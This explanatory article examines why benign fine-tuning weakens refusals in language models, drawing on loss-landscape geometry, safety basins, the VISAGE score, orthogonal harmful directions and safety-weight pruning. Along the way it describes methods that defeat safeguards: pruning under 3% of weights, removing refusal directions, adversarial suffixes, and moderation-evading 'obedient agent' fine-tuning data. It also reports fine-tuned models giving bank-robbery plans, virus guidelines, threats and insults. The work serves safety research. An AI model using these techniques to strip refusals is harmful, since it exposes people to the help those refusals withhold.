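# Why harmless fine-tuning erodes language model safety: the geometry of the loss landscape

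## How harmless fine-tuning data can undo safety training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it picks up general knowledge, including some that could help someone do harm. Developers then give the model safety training, usually together with training to follow instructions. They show it examples of good answers and then, in most cases, reward the kinds of answer that people prefer, until the model reliably refuses requests such as one for help with robbing a bank. After that, people who want to use the model often train it again on their own data to improve it at a particular job, such as answering customers, summarising reports or solving maths problems. Most researchers call this last stage fine-tuning.

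Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals that safety training put in place, so the model complies with more harmful requests than before. This is called safety erosion. It is expected when the new data contain harmful answers, but it also happens when the data contain nothing harmful. Most of the evidence comes from open models (whose weights anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights.

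### Weights, loss and curvature

A model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers its layers use to transform their inputs. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space with 8 billion dimensions. This point is usually written θ, and θ* marks the aligned weights, where safety training stopped and fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning moves the point, and the difference Δθ = θ − θ* is the weight update.

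Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce a loss L, normally the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the training data, where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the desired answer y after the prompt x. The loss landscape is this loss as a function of all the weights at once, with hills where the model does badly and valleys where it does well. The gradient ∇L lists the slope for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Refusals affect these updates only if the training data contain them.

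The slopes of the loss change as the model's parameters change, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how. For a direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature along v, which is large where the loss bends sharply and near zero where the slope stays constant. Because the slopes change, a training path that starts in one direction may later change direction.

Many people fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the inner dimension that B and A share), the addition has only 131,072 numbers to train. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training under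 1% of the weights typically brings large gains on the task.

To see how fine-tuning has affected refusals, a developer needs to measure how far the model's answers to harmful requests have shifted, which the fine-tuning loss doesn't show. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the aligned model's probability distribution over answers to a request with the fine-tuned model's distribution for the same request. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

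Close to θ*, a single matrix is enough to approximate it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the Fisher matrix F = E[g gᵀ], where g = ∇ log π_θ*(y|x) is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. The average runs over prompts x and over answers y that the aligned model itself would give. For a small update,

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

with an error that grows as the cube of the update's length. There is no first-order term because KL is zero at θ* and cannot go below zero, so it has to start out flat. (F is in fact the Hessian of this KL at θ*.)

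Two weights are enough to see the formula at work. Suppose a model with weights a and b faces one harmful request and can only refuse or comply. Let the log-odds of refusing be 2.2 + 10a + 0.1b, with aligned weights a = b = 0, so that the model refuses 90% of the time. For a two-way choice like this, F has 9 and 0.0009 on its diagonal and 0.09 in the other two places, and the formula becomes

KL ≈ ½ × 0.09 × (10Δa + 0.1Δb)².

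Lowering a by 0.1 gives an estimated KL of 0.045 (the exact value is nearer 0.06, because the step is not very small), and the refusal rate drops from 90% to 77%. Lowering b by 0.1 instead gives a KL of 0.0000045, ten thousand times less, and the refusal rate stays at 89.9%. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore raise KL more than a much larger change in an insensitive one. For example, lowering b by 0.1 and a by just 0.01 gives a KL of 0.00054, about 120 times that from lowering b alone, even though about 99% of the update's squared length lies along b.

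In a real model, F has billions of rows, and each sensitive direction is a mixture of many weights. These directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. When F is computed on harmful requests, those few directions span the safety-sensitive subspace, the part of weight space where a short step changes refusals most.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work starts from a result published by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two leading models of the time, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through an online service without access to the weights. The team used three common datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar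 set for questions about images, which they used only on Llama-2. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings.

The test uses 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4, given the policy, graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

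| Model | Data | Harmfulness rate, before → after | Mean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | 1.05 → 1.95 |

The starting values differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. Fine-tuning weakened safety in all five cases but did not eliminate it. When the same team trained the models on 100 openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate reached 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2.

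They also wrote ten conversations that only look harmless, in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on these ten examples for ten passes raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

Benign data here means fine-tuning data with no harmful requests, no harmful answers and no bad advice. This is stricter than requiring the data to pass a filter, because it excludes wrong medical or financial advice even when every question is innocent and no single word would alarm a moderator. An answer that would injure or ruin someone who followed it is harmful, and training on it teaches the model to give more like it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar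 line for computer code. It classes training on insecure code as "narrowly adversarial". Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that such training makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Harm in the data is an obvious possible cause in these cases, but it can't explain the effect of training on Alpaca.

### What later tests found

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, with 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples. The team counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Across the seven models in the main experiment, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 of 21, and on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions,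 in 15 of 21. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and with 34% to 59% after training on Alpaca or Dolly. It originally refused in one sentence to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on Alpaca it gave a numbered plan.

Harmless fine-tuning also makes larger models less safe. In the same grid, Qwen3-32B rose from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% after training on the instruction sets, a smaller increase than for most of the other models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on Dolly made Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights substantially more harmful.

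The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples raised aligned models' harmful compliance from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. In *SafeGene* (2026), average harmful compliance across five model families and four tasks rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Specialist data can also weaken safety. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), training on telecommunications text raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 5.0% to 36.7%. Some of the variation comes from the examples in the data and from training settings such as the learning rate.

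Results differ most for maths data. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, left refusals largely intact in seven of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if anything, refused slightly more. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Yet in *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same Llama model lost a substantial part of its safety after LoRA training on GSM8K, and in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the problems also made Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B more compliant with harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found mixed effects, with harmful answers rising from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and falling from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-4B. These teams used different training settings, test requests and judges, so the conflict is hard to resolve from outside. The safest reading is that maths training erodes refusals in some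 models under some settings, and does so less dependably than general instruction data.

There is little evidence from commercial services. The most recent test with benign data appears to be by Fraser and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service in 2025. On average, the fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, the opposite of the 2023 result. The service's log showed an automatic check against OpenAI's usage policies before release, and the team suspected there were other safety measures, so the experiment could not separate the effect of training from that of the rest of the service. Partway through, OpenAI also flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test prompts. The experiment is becoming harder to repeat because OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers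 in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, but after benign fine-tuning the "attack" is often just the request itself. ASR counts all compliant answers equally, while the harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues counts only answers with the top grade, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

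Safety tests can produce thousands of answers, so a program usually judges them. The simplest programs search for stock refusal phrases. They undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, whose style of refusing changes, so the experiments in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used a language model as judge. Such judges can agree closely with each other. The two that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of answers from LoRA-trained models, but on only 93.3% after training of all the weights, and no human checked the labels. Agreement with people is harder to achieve. For answers to adversarial prompts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent relation between single judges' scores and human ratings.

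Fine-tuning can also lead judges to mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. The model then tended to answer everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, marked many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. Measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of the increase reflected a loss of coherence.

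A model's measured safety after fine-tuning also depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 model checkpoints from Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, repeating each training run five times and changing only the random seed (which sets things like the order of the examples). They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. In the worst case, a Llama model trained for four passes over Dolly complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also changed when the same model answered again with some randomness in its choice of words. Increasing that randomness made the Llama models more compliant on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. Cao and colleagues found a median gap of 5 points between seeds and, in one case, a gap of 26.

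The choice of test requests matters at least as much. One medically fine-tuned model in *SafeTune* (2026) scored 0.795 on one well-known benchmark and 0.221 on another. Of the 13 models in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the three whose safety ranking shifted most between test conditions were all fine-tuned for a specialized domain. The choice of requests can even change whether fine-tuning appears to improve or reduce safety. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K looked clearly safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

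The basic effect is still clear. Fraser and colleagues trained two open models on Alpaca and on Dolly, and both became much more harmful, whatever the seed. A jump from 0.7% to over 34% is also far too large to be noise. But a difference of a few points between two models, or two methods of protecting a model, means little when it rests on one run and one judge.

All these tests measure refusals, which are only one part of alignment. Alignment also includes honesty and good judgement about requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly fine. A model that refused everything would get a perfect ASR and be useless. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the fine-tuned model refused more often than the original, but when it did comply, it sometimes produced threats and insults that the original never had. Separate tests are therefore needed to measure how much other trained behaviour erodes along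 with refusals.

### Why unrelated training ought to be safe

Springer and colleagues explain why one might expect harmless fine-tuning not to erode safety at all. Suppose that refusals depend on d sensitive directions in the n-dimensional space of weights, and that an unrelated task pushes the weights in a direction that is random with respect to refusals. Then about d/n of the update's squared length falls in the sensitive subspace. For a model with 8 billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, which is a generous estimate, that is one part in 8 million. By the formula for KL, a small update of this kind would leave refusals almost unchanged.

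Training itself does not seem to cause the damage either. When Fraser and colleagues used the same procedure to train Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, most of the damage disappeared. So something in the new content matters, even when that content has no bearing on safety. A set of word problems, for example, contains no harmful requests, and so no examples of refusing or complying with them. The loss on these problems falls as the model's worked solutions improve, whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests. This leaves open why learning to solve the problems would change how it answers such requests.

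## Safety basins: how far the weights can move before refusals fail

If refusals depend on a few directions among billions, moving the weights in a random direction should leave refusals almost unchanged, even when the move is long. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on four open chat models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.2) and Vicuna-7B (version 1.5), which was fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 2. They added noise to the weights, without any training, and checked whether each model still refused harmful requests.

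### Moving the weights at random

To pick a direction, the team draws a random number from a normal distribution for every weight. Together these numbers form a vector d. Layers differ in scale, though, and noise that hardly affects a layer with large weights can swamp a layer with small ones. The team therefore stretches or shrinks each layer's part of d to the length of that layer's own weights:

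d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the vector of weights in layer i, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The team sets the weights to θ* + αd̂ and varies α. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights have moved by a tenth of their original length.

The tests vary α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps of about 0.05. At each point, the model responds to the first 80 requests in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. It always picks the most likely next token, so its responses involve no random sampling. A program searches the responses for stock refusal phrases, and the ASR is the share of responses without one.

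Near the aligned weights, the ASR stays close to its starting value. Further out, it rises so steeply that the team compares the curve to a step function. The flat region is the safety basin, and all four models had one, with different widths and depths. The shape was the same when the team used Llama Guard 2 as the judge, and when they switched to the policy-based requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. They had not expected a basin, because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that an aligned model might well have sat on a sharp point surrounded by unsafe models.

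At α = −0.25 along one random direction, Llama-2 gave guidelines for creating and distributing computer viruses, and it still solved a word problem about a company's spending. At α = 0.25 it refused the virus request but failed the word problem. At α = ±0.5 it produced strings of unconnected words. The phrase search counts these strings as successful attacks because they contain no refusal, so the ASR at the far ends overstates the harm. But the model's output stayed fluent up to about α = ±0.4, so the rise in ASR before that point reflects a real loss of refusals.

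The probability of refusing can fall inside the basin even while the ASR stays flat. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the log-odds of refusing were 2.2 + 10a + 0.1b. If b stays at zero, the log-odds reach zero at a = −0.22. A model that always gives its most likely answer keeps refusing until that point, so the measured ASR stays at zero while the probability of refusing falls from 90% to 50%. Then the ASR jumps to 100%. In a real test, the 80 requests reach this point at different distances, so the ASR rises less abruptly, but it still doesn't show the gradual drift in the probability of refusing. Part of the steepness may therefore come from how the team measured refusals.

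### The VISAGE score

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduced each curve to a single number, which they named VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], where α is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the attack success rate (ASR) at α, and S_max is its highest possible value, 100. The team averages the score over three random directions because using up to eight barely changed the result. A score of 85 means that the ASR averaged 15% over the points included in the score.

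| Model | ASR of the unmoved model (all 520 requests) | VISAGE, default system prompt | VISAGE, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 (with Llama 2's prompt) | 81.10 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 73.56 |

Llama-3 had no default prompt, so the team borrowed one. They also report a score of 73.26 for Vicuna in another table, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much.

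The basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. With the same weights, an older Mistral model, version 0.1, scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 without one. Without its prompt, one of the Vicuna models was at a local peak of the ASR, so small random changes to its weights made it safer.

The formula leaves out every point where the ASR has reached 100%. A basin with an ASR of 0 inside and 100% outside would therefore score 100 whether its edge was at α = 0.05 or α = 0.4. So VISAGE mostly measures depth. The team describes it that way and leaves a measure of width to future work. For fine-tuning, width seems to matter at least as much.

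The team also proposes using VISAGE to estimate the risk of fine-tuning in advance, but the evidence is thin. They fine-tuned only two models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. Llama-2, which has the higher VISAGE score, reached an ASR of 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4%, against 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7% for Vicuna. Llama-2 did better, as predicted, but only by 1 to 4 points, and Vicuna was already about 2 points worse before fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses the score, with 100 random directions instead of three, and describes models with higher scores as needing more harmful data before their alignment breaks. Both papers' claims concern harmful data, so it remains open whether VISAGE can predict erosion from benign data.

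### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was specific to safety. They moved Llama-2's weights in a random direction and tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions in abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, without a flat region or a sudden jump, and the curve was different for each subject. The model did as well in algebra at α = 0.2 as at any other point, and slightly better in foreign policy at α = 0.15 than with its original weights.

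Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, instead found basins for many abilities, and they attribute the disagreement to the choice of metric. That is plausible, because an all-or-nothing test of refusal can make a gradual change look much more abrupt.

In their account, the basins are nested. Pre-training creates a large "basic capability" basin, in which the model can still use language. Later training creates smaller basins inside it for abilities such as maths, coding and safety. A model can therefore leave the safety basin while staying well inside the basic one. The Llama-2 answers at α = −0.25 are consistent with this, since the model no longer refused a harmful request but could still write and calculate. So are the many fine-tuned models that are fluent and good at their new task but comply with harmful requests.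 At α = 0.25, the model still refused but got the arithmetic wrong, which suggests that the order in which specific abilities fail depends on the direction in which the weights move.

Larger models have wider basins. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a model with 0.5 billion weights, while the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in Llama-2 with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion. But a wide basin has not kept large models safe in practice. Qwen3-32B also became more compliant after benign fine-tuning in experiments by Cao and colleagues.

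The conference version of *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen et al.) argues that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. This offers limited reassurance because the basin is narrower in some directions than in others.

### Why random moves do so little damage

As the previous section noted, a random move puts about d/n of its squared length into d sensitive directions. The squares of the n coordinates of a random direction of length one add up to 1, and all have the same average, so each averages 1/n and any d of them add up to d/n on average. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so this remains true when the axes are rotated to match any d perpendicular directions, including those of the safety-sensitive subspace.

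With n = 7 billion weights and d = 100 sensitive directions, the share is

d/n = 100 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000014,

or about 1.4 parts in 100 million. It hardly varies from one random direction to the next: the chance of drawing one with twice this share is below one in a million. In terms of length instead of squared length, the sensitive part is √(d/n), or about 1/8,400 of the whole move.

Springer and colleagues turn this into a statement about refusals. For a small random step of length η, they show that the expected KL divergence is

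E[KL] ≈ η² Tr(F) / (2n),

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix. Dividing it by n gives the average curvature over all directions, nearly all of which have almost none. A step of the same length straight along the most sensitive direction gives ½η²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Suppose that 100 directions share one eigenvalue and all the others are zero. The second step then causes 70 million times as much divergence as the first. Because KL grows with the square of the distance, a random step can be about 8,400 times as long as a step inside the sensitive subspace and change the model's refusals by the same amount.

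This accounts for a wide basin under random movement, but the formula holds only for small steps, and the edge of the basin is farther away than that. By the time every layer has moved by a quarter of its length, the approximation may have failed, and some of the damage may come from a general breakdown of the model that has little to do with the sensitive directions.

The number of weights also does not by itself explain why larger models have wider basins. In the units that Peng and colleagues use, a step has length α‖θ*‖. If a model has n weights of typical size w, then ‖θ*‖² is about nw², and the expected divergence is about ½α²w²Tr(F), ignoring differences between layers. The n cancels because a larger model spreads a random step over more directions, but the step is also longer. Within this approximation, a larger model can have a wider basin only if its weights are smaller or its total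 curvature, Tr(F), is lower.

### Training does not move at random

Springer and colleagues point out that the reassuring result assumes that the update is random and that F, and with it the sensitive subspace, stays the same throughout training. They argue that both assumptions fail in practice. A fine-tuning update has a lot of structure because every step follows the gradient of one particular task. Springer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights made refusals collapse when the weights were chosen for their role in safety, but had a negligible effect when they were chosen at random.

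Peng and colleagues found the same difference when they plotted the path of a fine-tuning run on their landscape. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the whole path and shows almost none of the movement, so they used the straight line from the aligned weights to the final fine-tuned weights. Along that line, each of five passes over 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2 further from its starting point, and it ended up outside the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model was still inside the basin after ten passes, with an ASR of 0.2%. Both runs started from the same weights, so the different outcomes came from the training data.

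Chen and colleagues find that the landscape is a basin along most directions, but closer to a cliff along a worst-case direction, where performance falls fastest for a given distance. Fine-tuning directions lie between these two.

Their distances show that the width of the typical basin is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will weaken refusals. They put the basin's radius at about 251, which is the length of a noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14, about 1/80 of that radius, and fine-tuning on AdvBench moved them by 0.071, about 1/3,500 of it. The radius is a rough figure, since the paper uses noise levels up to 0.03 elsewhere, but a larger radius would make the contrast stronger. Training on Alpaca reliably weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, even though the distance it moved the weights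 was so small compared with the radius.

The calculation with 100 sensitive directions shows how this can happen. A random move of length 251 travels only about 251/8,400 = 0.03 within the sensitive subspace. An update of length 3.14 travels just as far there if a little under 1% of its length, or less than one part in 10,000 of its squared length, lies in the subspace. Such an update would still be almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The AdvBench update would need about 42% of its length in the subspace to travel that far. The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because it assumes that there are 100 sensitive directions and that only movement within their subspace matters. A guarantee based only on distance from the aligned weights has to be strict because it must hold even for the worst direction.

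### When "orthogonal" directions are dangerous

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the weights at right angles to the "alignment direction" quickly destroys safety. This seems to contradict the evidence for a wide basin under random movement. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is at right angles to any given one, so if all such directions were dangerous, there could be no wide basin.

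Their alignment direction is the difference between two sets of weights,

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned,

where the unaligned model is the base model before its developers trained it to be a safe assistant. The team then measured how far they could move the weights along a given direction before the model stopped being safe. They did this for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It.

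| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin", which is long in one direction and very short in another. Safety must also fail eventually along the alignment direction, at least going backwards, because that line leads to the unaligned model. Peng and colleagues had plotted the landscape along the same line for Llama-2 and found a flat region around the aligned weights, with a much higher ASR at the base model.

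The harmful direction in the table is the one in which the weights move during fine-tuning on harmful examples. The team obtained such directions by training Llama-2 on 10 to 500 harmful samples. They found that these directions are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and they called the perpendicular part the orthogonal harmful direction. So the short distances in the table belong to a direction that training had specifically found for producing harmful answers. They say nothing about a typical perpendicular direction. (The paper also mentions sampling 20 directions for its landscape plots, but does not specify which.)

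Harmful and random directions are both almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, but random moves leave refusals intact over long distances, so being perpendicular is not what makes a direction dangerous. The team measured the angles using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity to the alignment direction was 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, corresponding to angles of 89.96 and 89.5 degrees.

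The smaller cosine is weak evidence that alignment has given the space a special structure, although Yang and colleagues interpret it that way. Peng and colleagues' formula for the typical cosine between random directions in n dimensions, √(2/(πn)), gives about 0.00001 for 7 billion dimensions. The reported value for random directions is almost 900 times that, so the comparison probably used a much smaller space or vectors that were not independent. The tolerated distances are better evidence that the basin is wider in some directions than in others.

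The broad claim about orthogonal directions comes from a later step in the paper. Developers cannot easily predict which direction harmful training would take, but they can easily compute the alignment direction when both models are public. The team therefore uses all directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as a stand-in for the harmful one, and their training method penalises movement in those directions. This may be a useful precaution, but it treats a vast number of harmless directions as dangerous.

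The two results are therefore compatible. Refusals fail almost at once along a few of the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction but survive a long move along billions of others, and a random step almost never has a large component along the few. If the two studies use the same units, as their shared method suggests, the landscape plots of Peng and colleagues could not have resolved the narrow part of the basin even along the harmful direction, because their test points were 0.05 apart and the tolerated distances in that direction are all below 0.015.

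Benign fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that isn't random and presumably differs from the harmful one. Yang and colleagues also derived directions from benign training, but their table of tolerated distances covers only the alignment and harmful directions. How far the weights can safely move during benign fine-tuning depends on how much of the update lies in the sensitive subspace.

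## Overlap between task updates and safety-relevant directions

Researchers measure the overlap between fine-tuning and safety in two ways. Some compare the slope of the fine-tuning loss with the slope of a safety loss. Others estimate how much a whole weight update changes the model's answers to harmful requests. In a well-aligned model, the two measures can give very different results for the same update.

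### The gradient cosine

Take a safety loss L_safety, the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over harmful requests x paired with refusals y. Its gradient is g_safety, and g_task is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. One training step moves the weights by −ηg_task, which changes the safety loss by about

ΔL_safety ≈ −η g_safety · g_task.

The dot product of the two gradients equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The step also makes refusals more likely if the cosine is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If the cosine is zero, the step has no first-order effect on refusals.

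In the earlier model with two weights and refusal log-odds of 2.2 + 10a + 0.1b, the safety loss at a = b = 0 is 0.105, and its gradient is about (−1, −0.01). If the task gradient is (0.1, 1), which lies almost entirely along b, the cosine between the two gradients is −0.11. A step with η = 0.1 lowers a by 0.01 and b by 0.1. The formula predicts that the safety loss rises by 0.011, and the exact rise is 0.0115.

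### The Fisher cost

The other measure is the KL estimate ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, or Fisher cost. For the same step it is 0.00054, about a twentieth of the rise in the safety loss. The safety loss is lowest for a model that always refuses, and the aligned model refuses 90% of the time, so the loss still has a slope there. KL measures the change from the aligned model, so its slope there is zero.

The average slope is also zero if the safety loss uses the aligned model's own answers. The model in the example refuses nine times out of ten, and the slope of −log π with respect to the log-odds is −0.1 for a refusal and +0.9 for a compliant answer. The average slope is therefore 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the curvature in F. So the safety loss can have zero gradient and still rise sharply when the weights move.

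Springer and colleagues assume that safety training ends at such a minimum, where the model's answers match the ones its developers wanted. They call this assumption idealised and show that a weaker local condition is enough for their results. Close to the minimum, g_safety is nearly zero and its direction depends mostly on which requests happened to be in the sample. The cosine is then a poor predictor of the damage, which depends on curvature.

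The Fisher cost also grows differently with distance. If training repeats the step from the example ten times, the first-order estimate grows tenfold, to 0.11, while the Fisher cost grows a hundredfold, to 0.054. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 75%. When all sensitive directions have the same curvature λ and the others have none, the cost is

½ × λ × (share of squared length in the sensitive subspace) × ‖Δθ‖².

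The damage therefore depends on the update's length and on the curvature as well as on the share.

The Fisher estimate of KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether an update makes a model refuse less or more. It can also be far too low for a very confident model. At a 99.9% refusal rate, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is about 0.001, compared with 0.09 at a 90% rate. If fine-tuning lowers the rate from 99.9% to 50%, the estimate is 0.024, while the true KL is about 0.69. Many chat models refuse more than 99% of plain harmful requests, so this error could matter in practice.

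### Weights that only refusals need

The idea that safety depends on a small share of the weights comes largely from a pruning experiment by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat by |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|, an estimate of how much setting that weight to zero would change the loss. They computed one set of scores from 420 harmful instructions with refusals by the 7-billion-weight model, and another from ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then selected the weights that scored high on the first set but not on the second.

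Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way raised the ASR to nearly 100% on 100 AdvBench instructions. Average accuracy on six standard tests of language understanding stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original 7-billion-weight model. This loss is larger than it looks because guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests have two options and the other three mostly have four.

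The team also removed directions instead of single weights. In each weight matrix, they protected the 96 directions that mattered most for ordinary instructions, then took the six that mattered most for refusals and removed the part of them that didn't overlap with the protected directions. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 71%, and to 97% with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to break refusals), while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

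Without protection for ordinary abilities, however, removing the top safety weights cut accuracy to about 0.35, and removing just the top safety direction out of 4,096 cut it to 0.38, both roughly what guessing would give. So the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for writing sentences at all, and the 3% is the part of the network that matters for refusals but not for ordinary text.

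Wei and colleagues then tried freezing the top safety weights while they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on a few Alpaca examples:

| Share of weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing nearly half the weights made no difference when fine-tuning on 50 or 100 examples. The team judged responses by searching for refusal phrases, so the absolute levels may be too high. They suggest that fine-tuning may open new routes around the original safety mechanism.

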